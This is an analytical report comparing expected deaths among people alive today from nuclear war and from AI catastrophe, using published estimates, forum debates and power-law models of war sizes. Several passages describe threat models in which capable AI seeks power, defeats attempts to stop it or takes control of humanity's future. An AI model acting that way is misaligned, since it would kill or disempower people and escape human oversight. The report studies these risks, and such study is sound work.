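# Expected deaths among people alive today: nuclear war compared with AI catastrophe

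## What is being compared and how expected deaths are counted

Most lists of dangers that could kill billions of people include both nuclear war and artificial intelligence (AI). A nuclear war would kill people first through blast, fire and radiation, and then perhaps through famine, if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. The danger from AI is newer and harder to define. Systems more capable than people might pursue goals that nobody intended and defeat every attempt to stop them, or people might use such systems to kill on a global scale.

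This report compares the expected death tolls of nuclear war and AI catastrophe among people alive today. This is narrower than the usual comparison, which is about which of the two is more likely to end humanity or ruin its long-term future. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026). The term "present generation" refers to these people and excludes anyone born later.

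### Why the ranking can change

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come afterward. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) separated these two losses by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He held that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old. The descendants of the first war's survivors could still have that future.

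If we count only people alive today, most people are right that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. Of the 8.2 billion people alive, the war would kill about 8.1 billion, and extinction would kill the other 82 million as well.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to members of the British public, with 80% in place of 99%. Of the 213 who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% said the larger difference was between 80% dead and 100% dead. The share was 77% in a separate group who read that survivors would go on to a very long future, better than today in every way. Without that prompt, most people seem to judge by the number of dead. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*,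 a later study, asked participants how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it came ahead of everything else. The median answer was roughly 30%, which also suggests that most participants did not give great weight to a vast future, because anyone who did would set a far lower threshold.

How much the future can matter depends on how many people one assumes will live in it. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes a case in which Earth supports ten billion people per century for a billion years, or a hundred quadrillion lives. In that case, extinction would mean about 25 million times as many lives lost as a war that kills half of the present generation and leaves the rest to rebuild. If only people alive today count, it would mean twice as many.

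The larger loss is usually called an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The term covers more than extinction. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives the examples of a nuclear war after which advanced civilization never returns and a totalitarian regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world. Such a regime need not kill many people. Conversely, a war could kill billions without being an existential catastrophe if humanity eventually recovered, even after many thousands of years.

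A probability of existential catastrophe can't stand in for a probability of mass death, and the difference matters a good deal in this comparison. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years. Ord puts existential catastrophe at 10% from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, a ratio of a hundred to one. But he puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war, whether or not humanity recovers, at about 5%. The ratio between the 10% for AI and this figure is only two to one, without accounting for how many people each event would kill.

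### Whose deaths count

The person-affecting view offers a moral reason to leave out future generations, though one can count expected deaths without accepting it. On this view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so failing to create happy people harms no one. Thornley quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote that we favor "making people happy" but are "neutral about making happy people". Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, similarly distinguishes a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of existing people, from an impersonal one, which includes all possible future generations.

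Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on person-affecting views. That uncertainty concerns the lost future, and the deaths still count. *Ethics of existential risk*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site about doing as much good as possible with limited resources), argues that an existential catastrophe could be among the worst things imaginable even if future people count for nothing, because it would cut short the life of everyone now alive. This argument applies to existential catastrophes that kill people, but less well to Greaves's example of a permanent dictatorship.

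The same entry uses "near-termist" and "person-affecting" as two names for this kind of argument, but the terms differ in meaning. A neartermist sets priorities by effects on people living now or in the next few decades. In 2018, Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organization, described such a worldview as judging grants by how well they improve human lives on a relatively short time horizon. That description doesn't exclude a child born in 2030, but presentism, the narrowest of several person-affecting views, does, because it counts only people who exist now.

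A neartermist therefore counts the death of a child born in 2030 and killed in a war in 2035, while a presentist does not. The two headcounts barely differ over a few years, but the gap grows over decades as more people are born (the U.S. Census Bureau projects a world population of 9 billion by 2039) and people alive today age and die.

### The basic sum

Expected deaths are the number of deaths in each possible outcome, multiplied by that outcome's probability, then added up. For a single kind of catastrophe this reduces to

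expected deaths = P × D

where P is the probability that the catastrophe happens within some period and D is the average number of people it kills if it does.

The average in that definition can be very different from the death toll of the most likely war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next few decades hold a 4% chance of a limited nuclear war that kills 50 million people and a 1% chance of an all-out war that kills 4 billion. The limited war contributes 2 million expected deaths and the all-out war contributes 40 million. The total is 42 million, which is equivalent to a 5% chance of a war that kills 840 million on average, though neither war would kill that number. The all-out war accounts for nearly all of the total, so an estimate based on the most likely kind of war would miss most of the expected deaths.

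P and D also have to describe the same event. The largest expert survey of nuclear risk defined a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people. Shulman and Thornley reserve "global catastrophe" for events that kill at least 5 billion. Multiplying the chance of the first by the death toll of the second would greatly overstate expected deaths. The same problem can arise with estimates for an AI catastrophe, an event in which AI systems or people using them cause deaths on a global scale, because their thresholds also vary.

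Dividing expected deaths by population gives the average person's risk of dying in the event. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's figures of 10% for AI and 5% for nuclear war with 3% for engineered pandemics to get a risk of at least 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. A catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people kills at least five-ninths of the population, and five-ninths of 1.85% is 1.03%. After an allowance for Americans who will die of something else within the decade, the average U.S. citizen's risk is about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The calculation assumes that everyone's risk is equal and that every existential catastrophe from AI kills at least 5 billion people, though the definition of "existential catastrophe" does not guarantee this.

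The three risks combine to 17% rather than 18% because adding them would double-count cases in which more than one of the disasters would have struck. Shulman and Thornley assume the risks are independent, so they multiply the chances of escaping each one (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%) and subtract the result from 100%. The correction is small because the probabilities are low.

Everyone alive today will die eventually, so the expected deaths from a catastrophe include only people it would kill before something else did. Bostrom puts current deaths at 170,000 a day, about 62 million a year. Bostrom weighs the lives that superintelligent AI might save through better medicine against the lives it might take, but expected deaths are a gross figure that counts only the lives taken.

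### Yearly risk and cumulative risk

Some published estimates give the chance of a catastrophe per year, others the chance over a decade or a century. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls these period risk and cumulative risk and gives the standard link between them. If the chance of catastrophe in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n such years in a row is (1 − p)^n. What remains is the chance of at least one catastrophe:

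cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To go the other way, one solves for p:

p = 1 − (1 − cumulative risk)^(1/n)

A 5% risk over 20 years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of about 0.26%, because the twentieth root of 0.95 is about 0.9974. Dividing 5% by 20 gives 0.25%, which is close enough for most purposes.

The shortcut fails once the risks or the periods get large. A risk of 1% a year comes to 63% over a century, while simple multiplication would give 100%. In Thorstad's example, which runs for a billion years, even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long requires a risk per century below two in a million. A comparison confined to people now alive covers only decades, so it mostly avoids this problem.

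It still assumes that the risk is the same every year. Shulman and Thornley make that assumption for their 1.85%, but give reasons to doubt it. The most dangerous years for AI might be more than a decade away. Much of the nuclear risk might come from future technologies that make a country doubt its ability to retaliate after an attack, and so tempt someone to strike first. They add that humanity will probably be better prepared by then, which would reduce the later risk. A yearly figure derived from a longer estimate is an average, and may not closely match the risk in any particular year.

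### Extinction risk against certain deaths

Measured by expected deaths, a 5% risk of human extinction is as bad as the certain death of 5% of humanity, which some people will find odd. Both come to 410 million expected deaths, and in both the average person faces a 5% chance of dying. For someone who gives great weight to future generations, the extinction risk is much worse, because it puts all future generations at stake, while the certain deaths put almost none at stake if the survivors carry on.

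One can dispute the equivalence without considering the future. The first prospect has a 95% chance of leaving everyone unharmed, while the second is certain to harm some people, yet a risk-averse person may dread the first more. Comparing them by expected deaths treats them as equal, which assumes neutrality toward risk. This assumption is separate from the question of whose deaths count.

The equivalence matters in practice when reducing one danger would increase the other. For example, a policy might lower the chance of extinction from AI by one percentage point but raise by ten percentage points the chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity. It would prevent 82 million expected deaths and add 82 million, so counting only people alive today, adopting it would be no better or worse than rejecting it. If we also give future generations much weight, the policy looks clearly worthwhile.

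The expected number of lives saved by reducing a risk depends on the absolute change in that risk, measured in percentage points. Thorstad warns that a "20% reduction" can be relative, as when the risk falls from 10% to 8%, or absolute, as when it falls from 30% to 10%.

### The break-even probability

How likely would AI have to be to kill everyone for its expected deaths to equal those from nuclear war? Call that chance q, and let N be the number of people alive. AI's expected deaths are then q × N, and nuclear war's are P × D over the same period. Setting the two equal and dividing by N gives

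break-even q = P × (D / N)

D / N is the share of humanity that a war would kill on average, so the break-even probability is the chance of war multiplied by that share. If a war had a 4% chance of happening and would kill a quarter of humanity on average, a 1% chance of AI killing everyone would give the same number of expected deaths.

A nuclear war can't kill more than everyone, so the break-even probability can't exceed the probability of the war. If AI is more likely to kill everyone than a nuclear war is to happen, AI has the higher expected deaths, however many people would die in a famine after the war. If AI is less likely to kill everyone than a nuclear war is to happen, the ranking could depend on the size of the famine.

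An AI catastrophe might also leave survivors. If it killed only a share g of humanity, the break-even probability would rise to P × (D / N) / g, which is twice the value for extinction when g is one half.

The choice of period can also change the break-even probability. If the yearly chance of nuclear war stays at 0.25% and the average war kills half of humanity, the break-even probability is about 1.2% over 10 years and about 4.8% over 40. If the danger from AI also built up steadily, its probability would rise roughly in step and the ranking would stay the same. If most of that danger fell within the next decade, a longer period would add expected deaths from nuclear war but few from AI, and the ranking could reverse even if nobody's view of either risk had changed.

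## The view that AI is the larger threat to people alive today

Many people who rank AI as the greatest global danger are longtermists, who think we should do much more to protect future generations. In 2022 several writers in the effective altruism movement argued that people have reason to worry about AI even if they don't accept longtermism, because it might kill people alive today.

### Why concern for the living might be enough

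In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander criticized the usual way of introducing the subject, which began with the moral standing of descendants in the year 30,000. He preferred "if you're under ~50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". Unaligned AI has goals that conflict with what people want. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) by 2052, when someone just under 50 in 2022 would be just under 80.

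Alexander also thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would seldom disagree about what to do. To make them disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and taking a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance of preventing the war. He doubted that anyone would ever face such a choice.

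None of this shows that AI is a larger threat than nuclear war. Alexander applied the same argument to nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics. He noted that the average nuclear project tries to prevent a war that could happen in the next 10 to 30 years and might also kill you and everyone you know.

Neel Nanda (2022), in *Post 45: Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, came closer to a ranking. ("EA" is effective altruism and "x-risk" is existential risk.) Nanda worked full-time on AI safety and had recently joined the AI company Anthropic. He described himself as vaguely sympathetic to person-affecting views and gave people alive today significantly more weight than people in the distant future, but these disagreements with longtermists made almost no difference to what he thought he should do. He argued that a career spent on AI and biological risks would be justified if AI has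 at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, or if biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. His own estimate for AI was 10–20%, "with high uncertainty".

Nanda argued that human intelligence is not an upper limit. Evolution produced the human brain by an inefficient search, on a tight energy budget, in a skull that had to fit through the birth canal, and engineers could plausibly do better. People might then be in the position of gorillas, which survive mostly because humans want them to. Nanda added that it is notoriously hard to specify the right objective for an AI system, and that a capable system might seek power as a means to whatever objective it had. He thought this especially likely if the system could make and carry out plans and could work out how power over people would help it. These are good reasons to think the danger is real, but they don't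 establish a probability of 10–20%, which is a judgment.

A 1% chance of extinction from AI is a serious danger, but it may not be a larger one than nuclear war. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at 5%, which allows a rough comparison if we treat a century as a lifetime. If the chance of extinction from AI is 1%, expected deaths are higher from nuclear war as long as the war would kill more than a fifth of humanity on average. Expected deaths are higher from AI if its chance of causing extinction is 10%, even if the war would kill everyone.

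Nanda conceded that literal extinction is a very high bar, since it means killing Australian farmers, submarine crews and people in bunkers. He thought there was a much stronger case for a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. He didn't much mind the difference, though he said a longtermist should. The difference is also small when counting only deaths among people alive today, because the toll would be nearly the same if 99% of them died as if all of them did.

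The philosopher William MacAskill, one of longtermism's best-known advocates, replied to Alexander. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he thought the agreement between longtermists and people who care only about the present generation was fragile. AI might bring enormous benefits to people alive now, including much longer lives, so the second group could decide that the benefits outweighed the danger and try to speed AI up. This is a good objection to Alexander's claim that the two groups want the same things, but it doesn't change the expected number of deaths from AI, which this report counts without subtracting AI's benefits.

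### One person's chance of dying from AI

In July 2022, a 23-year-old man in the UK tried to quantify Alexander's point. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, published under the pseudonym AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022), compared his chance of dying from AI in the next 30 years with his chance of dying from anything else.

He used Cotra's forecast for the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, would first arrive in each year. A report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave him a 7.9% chance of existential catastrophe if AGI arrived, and official UK life tables gave him the chance of dying at each age from 23 onward. He multiplied each year's chance of AGI by 7.9% and added up the results for the years to 2052.

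He estimated a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years and a 5.3% chance of dying from all ordinary causes combined. If he died in that period, the chance that AI would be the cause was therefore 3.7 out of 9.0, or 41%. No single ordinary cause makes up more than a quarter of the 5.3%, or about 1.3%, so AI was his most likely cause of early death by a wide margin. The 3.7% implies about a 47% chance that AGI arrives by 2052, since 7.9% of 47% is 3.7%. Applied to everyone alive, a 3.7% risk would mean roughly 300 million expected deaths.

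That last figure is a little too high because, as the blogger nostalgebraist noticed, the author did not reduce the AI risk in later years to allow for the chance that he would already be dead. The error is small for a man of 23 but would be much larger for a man of 70, and many people alive today will die of other causes before 2052.

Nostalgebraist objected more to the 41%. Dying young is unlikely, and people who do die young probably die of the things that kill young people. The same reasoning could make buses look more alarming than Alzheimer's disease. The author replied that a death at 23 takes away many more years of life than a death at 83, which is true, and that he had wanted a vivid way to show that AI threatens people alive today. I think the complaint is right about the headline, but it doesn't affect the 3.7%, which is the relevant number for expected deaths.

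Another reader pointed out how uncertain the AI estimate was. AI's share of the author's risk of early death would be about 6% if the true AI risk were ten times lower than he estimated, and about 87% if it were ten times higher. The author thought his estimate was still worth comparing with a firmer one, even though it could be wrong in either direction. He suspected it was too low, since his own rough guess was a 25% chance of catastrophe given AGI and a 50% chance of AGI by 2040, which makes 12.5% by 2040 alone. But he admitted it might be too high, because almost everyone who had seriously estimated these risks already took them seriously.

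### What has happened to the forecast since

The 2022 timeline is now out of date. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast and concluded that an AGI date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Most dates now discussed fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had expected the effective computing power behind AI training, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% Cotra had assumed.

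Forecast dates for advanced AI have kept moving earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate when AI will at least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their median dates forward by about a year and a half, and the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its timelines slightly again.

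If AGI were certain to arrive within 30 years and nothing else in the 2022 calculation changed, the risk from AI would rise from 3.7% to the full 7.9%, which is more than the 5.3% from all ordinary causes. Any further increase would require a higher estimate of the danger once AGI exists. An earlier date also means that more people alive today would live to face the danger.

### The correction about nuclear war

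The author compared AI only with ordinary causes of death. A reader objected that this treated nuclear war and other catastrophes as negligible, and used the author's spreadsheet to estimate the risk from nuclear war. The reader assumed a 0.39% chance per year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, and a 50% chance that it would kill any given person in Britain. This gives a person in Britain about a 5.7% chance of being killed in such an exchange over 30 years, which is higher than the author's figure for ordinary causes and well above his 3.7% for AI.

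The author accepted the point and added a correction, explaining that he had been thinking in terms of existential risk, where AI dominates, and had forgotten that a disaster can kill a large share of humanity without threatening its survival. He found it more plausible that a future pandemic would kill 10–50% of people than that it would kill everyone. He wrote that nobody should take the post as an argument for prioritizing AI over other global catastrophes.

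Britain has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO, so its residents are probably in more danger from a nuclear war than most people are. For humanity as a whole, a 0.39% yearly chance of nuclear war comes to 11% over 30 years, and the average war would have to kill about a third of humanity to match a 3.7% chance of extinction from AI. If AGI were certain to arrive in that time, the chance of extinction from AI would be 7.9%, and the average war would have to kill about 70% of humanity to match it. The shift toward earlier AGI timelines since 2022 therefore considerably strengthens the case that AI is the larger threat, as long as the 7.9% is a chance of death.

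Another reader pointed out that Carlsmith's report is mainly about people losing control of the future to AI, which counts as an existential catastrophe whether or not they die. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on AISafetyIsNotLongtermist's post, thought AI systems might learn enough human values from human writing to keep people alive even after taking control. If only half of the catastrophes in Carlsmith's 7.9% killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, the post's 3.7% would fall below 2%. But Carlsmith had by then more than doubled his overall estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, which would roughly cancel that reduction.

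### How much of each existential risk falls on the living

Carl Shulman, Thornley's co-author on the cost-benefit paper, argued in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum that near-term extinction makes up a far larger share of the total existential risk from AI than of the total from nuclear war.

In a *Comment on “Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction”*, Shulman (2020) agreed that a war with current arsenals was very unlikely to kill everyone directly, though a new arms race could raise the odds. He thinks most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons comes from what might happen after a war. A war could wreck the NATO economies and leave China dominant just as powerful AI arrives, which he thinks would make permanent totalitarianism more likely. It could also end international cooperation or lead a state to release its biological weapons. The biological weapons would kill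 people alive today, but much of the other damage would fall on later generations.

An AI catastrophe that ruins humanity's future could well also kill the people alive today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existential risk is 10% from AI and 1% from nuclear weapons, and that near-term extinction accounts for 6 percentage points of the AI risk and 0.01 of the nuclear risk. Someone who counts only people alive today would still count 60% of the AI risk but only 1% of the nuclear risk. A large existential risk from AI is therefore a better guide to the danger for people alive today than a large existential risk from nuclear war would be.

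This still leaves out most of the people a nuclear war would kill. A war that killed three billion people, after which humanity recovered, would add three billion deaths to the toll among the living but nothing to either of the nuclear figures in that example. Shulman does take these deaths into account, and would judge efforts to protect developing countries from nuclear winter mainly by ordinary cost-benefit analysis. He nevertheless favored spending less than 1% as much on nuclear risk as on AI at the margin, partly because he saw "larger more likely near term risks from AI". That claim would make AI the larger threat to people alive today, but he attached no probabilities to it. His other reasons were that AI risk was more neglected and that work on it would achieve more. These are reasons about where to spend money, and they could hold even if nuclear war had the higher expected deaths.

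## The view that nuclear war ranks beside or above AI

Nuclear war could match or exceed AI in expected deaths if the count includes wars that humanity survives. Some writers reach this conclusion by multiplying the usual estimates of probability and death toll, while others argue from the sizes of past wars and disasters.

### Lifland's comparison

Alexander and Nanda did not convince Eli Lifland, the forecaster who now co-writes the AI timelines updates. He found it suspicious that people should do the same work whether or not they care about future people. He also noticed that Nanda had argued from the size of the risks without estimating how far money or effort could reduce them. In August 2022 he made his own rough comparison, counting only people alive now.

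For AI, Lifland took Ord's 10% chance of existential catastrophe this century and assumed that it would kill all 8 billion people. For nuclear war he started from a range given by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers, which put the chance over the next hundred years at 10–85%. He picked 40%. For the toll he used 5 billion, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez's estimate for a full-scale war. His inputs imply these expected deaths:

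nuclear war: 40% × 5 billion = 2 billion

AI: 10% × 8 billion = 0.8 billion

Lifland didn't write out these totals, but his inputs imply two and a half times as many expected deaths from nuclear war as from AI. The two would be equal if AI had a 25% chance of killing everyone.

In the discussion that followed, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, guessed that a worst-case nuclear war might kill 1–2 billion people, against 8 billion for extinction. On those figures, such a war would cause as many expected deaths as extinction if it were four to eight times as likely.

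### Why AI work still came out cheaper

Lifland nevertheless ranked work on AI ahead of work on nuclear war, because he was estimating what it costs to save a life.

| Use of money | Lifland's rough cost per life saved, present lives only |
|---|---|
| Existential risks in general (funding bar) | $125–$1,250 |
| AI risk | $375 |
| Animal welfare | $450 (per equivalent human life) |
| Biological risk | $1,000 |
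| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
| Global health, such as bed nets | $4,500 |

The cost per life saved is the cost of cutting a risk by 1% divided by 1% of its expected deaths, which is 8 million for AI and 20 million for nuclear war. Lifland assumed that a 1% cut would cost $3 billion for AI ($100 million a year for 30 years) and $25 billion for nuclear war, so saving a life would cost $375 through AI work and $1,250 through nuclear work. Nuclear war is 2.5 times as deadly on these figures, but a 1% cut costs more than eight times as much. Work on the larger danger can therefore be the worse use of money if the danger's tractability (how much a given amount of money or work reduces it) is low enough.

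Neither tractability figure has much evidence behind it. The AI figure came from an old 80,000 Hours estimate of what another $100 million a year would achieve. Lifland supplied the 30 years himself and had to guess whether "1%" meant a hundredth of the risk or a whole percentage point. He chose a hundredth of the risk. A whole percentage point would have cut the cost of AI work tenfold, to $37.50 a life. By contrast, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy thought the projects available to fund would reduce AI risk by substantially less than Lifland assumed.

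Lifland knew of no estimate for nuclear war, so he borrowed one from a paper on biological risk, which gave $250 billion as a conservative estimate of the cost of a 1% cut in risk. He divided this by ten for nuclear war, but the $1,000 in his row for biological risk requires dividing by about a hundred. Dividing by a hundred for nuclear war too would lower the cost of a 1% cut to $2.5 billion and the cost per life saved to $125, a third of the figure for AI. Nuclear work saves a life for less money than AI work whenever a 1% cut costs less than $7.5 billion. The ranking of nuclear war and AI therefore depends on a factor of ten that Lifland seems to have applied inconsistently.

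A commenter also objected that the top row isn't an estimate. It comes from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, which doesn't show that anyone could achieve that reduction for that amount.

None of this does much to weaken Lifland's own conclusion. He treated costs within a factor of ten or even a hundred as about equal, and concluded only that prioritizing existential risks far above everything else may require caring about future people.

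### Where the two billion comes from

The total of 2 billion deaths matters more here than the prices, and it is poorly supported. One commenter tried to trace the 80,000 Hours range to its source and found two very different candidates in a post by Rodriguez: a forecast of about 0.01% a year for a state's nuclear attack on Russia, and a survey figure of about 0.011% a year for human extinction through nuclear war. The commenter argued that nuclear war in general must be more likely than either of these narrow events, and that Lifland had seriously understated the deaths. But each figure comes to only about 1% over a century, far below the 40% Lifland had already used. The objection shows that the 40% had no clear source, but it gives little reason to raise that figure.

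A bigger problem is that the 40% and the 5 billion describe different events. The 80,000 Hours range covers nuclear war of any size, while 5 billion is the toll of a full-scale war. Ord, whose estimate Lifland used for AI, puts the chance of a full-scale war at about 5% over a century. At 5%, the expected deaths from nuclear war fall from 2 billion to 250 million, less than a third of the 800 million from AI. With Lifland's other inputs unchanged, nuclear war has more expected deaths than AI only if the chance of a full-scale war is above 16%.

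80,000 Hours has since revised its figures, and its *Nuclear war* now gives a 20–50% chance of a nuclear war of any size in the next hundred years and about a 1 in 10 chance that nuclear war kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100. From this it derives roughly a 1% chance that any given person will die in a nuclear war. Lifland's inputs imply 25%. The 1% is closer to a minimum than an average, because a war that kills more than 10% of humanity could kill far more. If such wars killed 40% of humanity on average, each person's risk would be 4%, or about 330 million expected deaths. That would put nuclear war beside AI but not above it, within a factor of three of Lifland's AI total.

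Two other objections in the comments concern time. The commenter who traced the sources argued that humanity will either get through the danger from AI or not, whereas nuclear weapons will threaten people for as long as technological civilization lasts. That is a reason to worry more about nuclear war if future generations count, but it hardly matters for people alive today, nearly all of whom will be dead in a century anyway. Another commenter noted that future people will gradually replace the present generation over the century, so both of Lifland's totals are too high. The correction is larger for nuclear war if its risk is spread evenly over the century and the danger from AI comes early.

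### The heavy-tail argument

The commenter who questioned the 40% also had a more general reason to rank AI lower. Catastrophe sizes probably follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which small events are common and enormous ones are rare but not negligible. The commenter thought "the vast majority" of expected deaths would come from catastrophes that do not cause extinction. If so, a ranking based on extinction risk omits most expected deaths, and including them raises nuclear war relative to AI.

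Wars give the best data for testing this. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analyzed 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found that the sizes of the larger ones fit a power law, where the chance that a war kills about x people is proportional to x^−α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Clauset estimated α at 1.53. Stephen Clare and Rani Martin, in *How bad could a war get*, reviewed seven analyses of battle deaths and found values from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60.

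For expected deaths we need the chance that a war kills *at least* x people. Adding up the chances of all the larger wars lowers the exponent by one:

P(at least x deaths) ∝ x^−(α − 1)

With α at 1.60, a war that reaches any given size has a 25% chance (10^−0.60) of growing at least ten times larger. Wars ten times as deadly are therefore a quarter as common, so each tenfold range of war sizes adds 2.5 times as many expected deaths as the range below it. If we count every predicted toll above the world's population as extinction, about 40% of all expected deaths come from extinction and 60% from smaller wars.

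The result changes somewhat if we include famines, plagues and other disasters. Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* covers the years since 1500 and finds a yearly chance of about 2% for events that kill 1% of humanity and about 0.2% for events that kill 10%. Events that kill ten times as many people are a tenth as likely, so each tenfold step in size adds the same number of expected deaths. If this pattern holds all the way up to extinction, extinction would account for a modest share of the total.

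Power laws may overstate how likely the largest wars are, as the researcher Vasco Grilo has argued in several posts. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo 2024) uses estimates of conflict deaths from 1400 to 2000. When deaths are measured as shares of world population, 76% of them occurred in years when conflict killed between 0.1% and 1% of humanity. No year exceeded 1%, and above about 0.1% the frequency fell much faster than a power law would predict. The early data are very thin. Grilo scaled them up using a guess by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, that the records capture only about 4% of the deaths in 1400. But Grilo also points out that deaths can't exceed the number of people alive, so a power law must fail at some size.

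Commenting on a draft of Grilo's earlier post *Can a war cause human extinction*, Clauset wrote that chance distorts data most at the extreme end of a distribution, so a visible bend there is weak evidence of a real one. He added that such extrapolations in general "are fun, but they are not science". If Grilo is right about the bend, the commenter's claim about the vast majority is probably right too, at least for wars, but Clauset's warning applies to confident claims in either direction.

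### Grilo's calculation against a high AI estimate

Grilo then used the heavy tail to argue against high estimates of extinction risk from AI. In a forum exchange about the decade from 2025 to 2034, a donor named Michael had given off-the-cuff estimates of a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 30% chance that AI causes extinction. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6% chance of extinction in the decade.

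Grilo then asked what a 6% chance of extinction implies about smaller disasters. Using the mean of 1.60 from Clare and Martin's review, he calculated that a catastrophe has a 0.1^1.60, or 2.51%, chance of becoming ten times as large. A 6% chance of extinction would then require a 239% chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity (6% divided by 2.51%). No probability can exceed 100%, so he concluded that the 6% was far too high.

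Grilo mistakenly used 1.60 as the exponent for the chance of a war of *at least* a given size. That number is α, which describes the chance of a war of about a given size, and the right exponent is 0.60. Figures that Clare and Martin quote from the political scientist Bear Braumoeller show the difference. His model gives any new war a 1 in 200 chance of being at least twice as bad as the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people. The larger war is about 240 times as large but only 17 times less likely. With an exponent of 1.60, it would be more than 6,000 times less likely.

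With an exponent of 0.60, the chance of a tenfold increase is 25%, and the implied chance of losing at least a tenth of humanity is 24%. That is possible, so the contradiction disappears, but it is still very high. Steinhardt's record suggests about 2% a decade for disasters of that size from all causes, and Michael himself put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at roughly 1 in 1,000. Anyone who believes both the 6% and the power law must also accept many smaller AI disasters.

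Including AI disasters that kill between a tenth of humanity and nearly all of it would add about 440 million expected deaths to the 490 million from extinction. The heavy tail would move nuclear war up the ranking only if it led people to lower their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction.

### Does AI risk belong to that distribution?

Michael argued that a power law doesn't fit deaths from AI, because he expected superintelligent AI to kill either everyone or no one. He thought power laws suit mixtures of many different kinds of event, such as mass deaths from all causes. He could imagine AI killing a tenth of humanity, for instance if a country gave an AI system control of its nuclear weapons and the system attacked cities, but he thought this much less likely than extinction.

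This argument has some merit, because there are limits on how large wars grow. Clare and Martin discuss suggestions that the public turns against a war as more people are drawn into it, that huge wars become too complicated to manage, and that nobody would keep fighting once 90% of people were dead. An AI system trying to remove humanity as an obstacle would have no such reason to stop partway. But people might also use AI to fight a war or design a pathogen, and those disasters would probably vary in size much as past ones have.

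Forecasters disagree about the mixture. Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, compiled predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus for the rest of the century. They gave AI and nuclear war the same 9.6% chance of killing at least a tenth of humanity, but divided it very differently:

| Share of humanity killed | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 10–95% | 2.4% | 9.2% |
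| Over 95% | 7.2% | 0.4% |

Using the midpoint of each band gives expected deaths of 8.3% of humanity for AI and 5.2% for nuclear war, or about 680 million and 430 million people. This probably overstates deaths from nuclear war, since it assumes that the typical war in the lower band kills more than half of humanity. But the AI forecasts may also be too high. Grilo noticed that the same site gave only a 4.2% chance that *any* catastrophe would kill over 95% of people, lower than its 7.2% for AI alone. Replacing the 7.2% with 4.2% and keeping everything else the same lowers AI's expected deaths to 5.3% of humanity, almost equal to the 5.2% for nuclear war.

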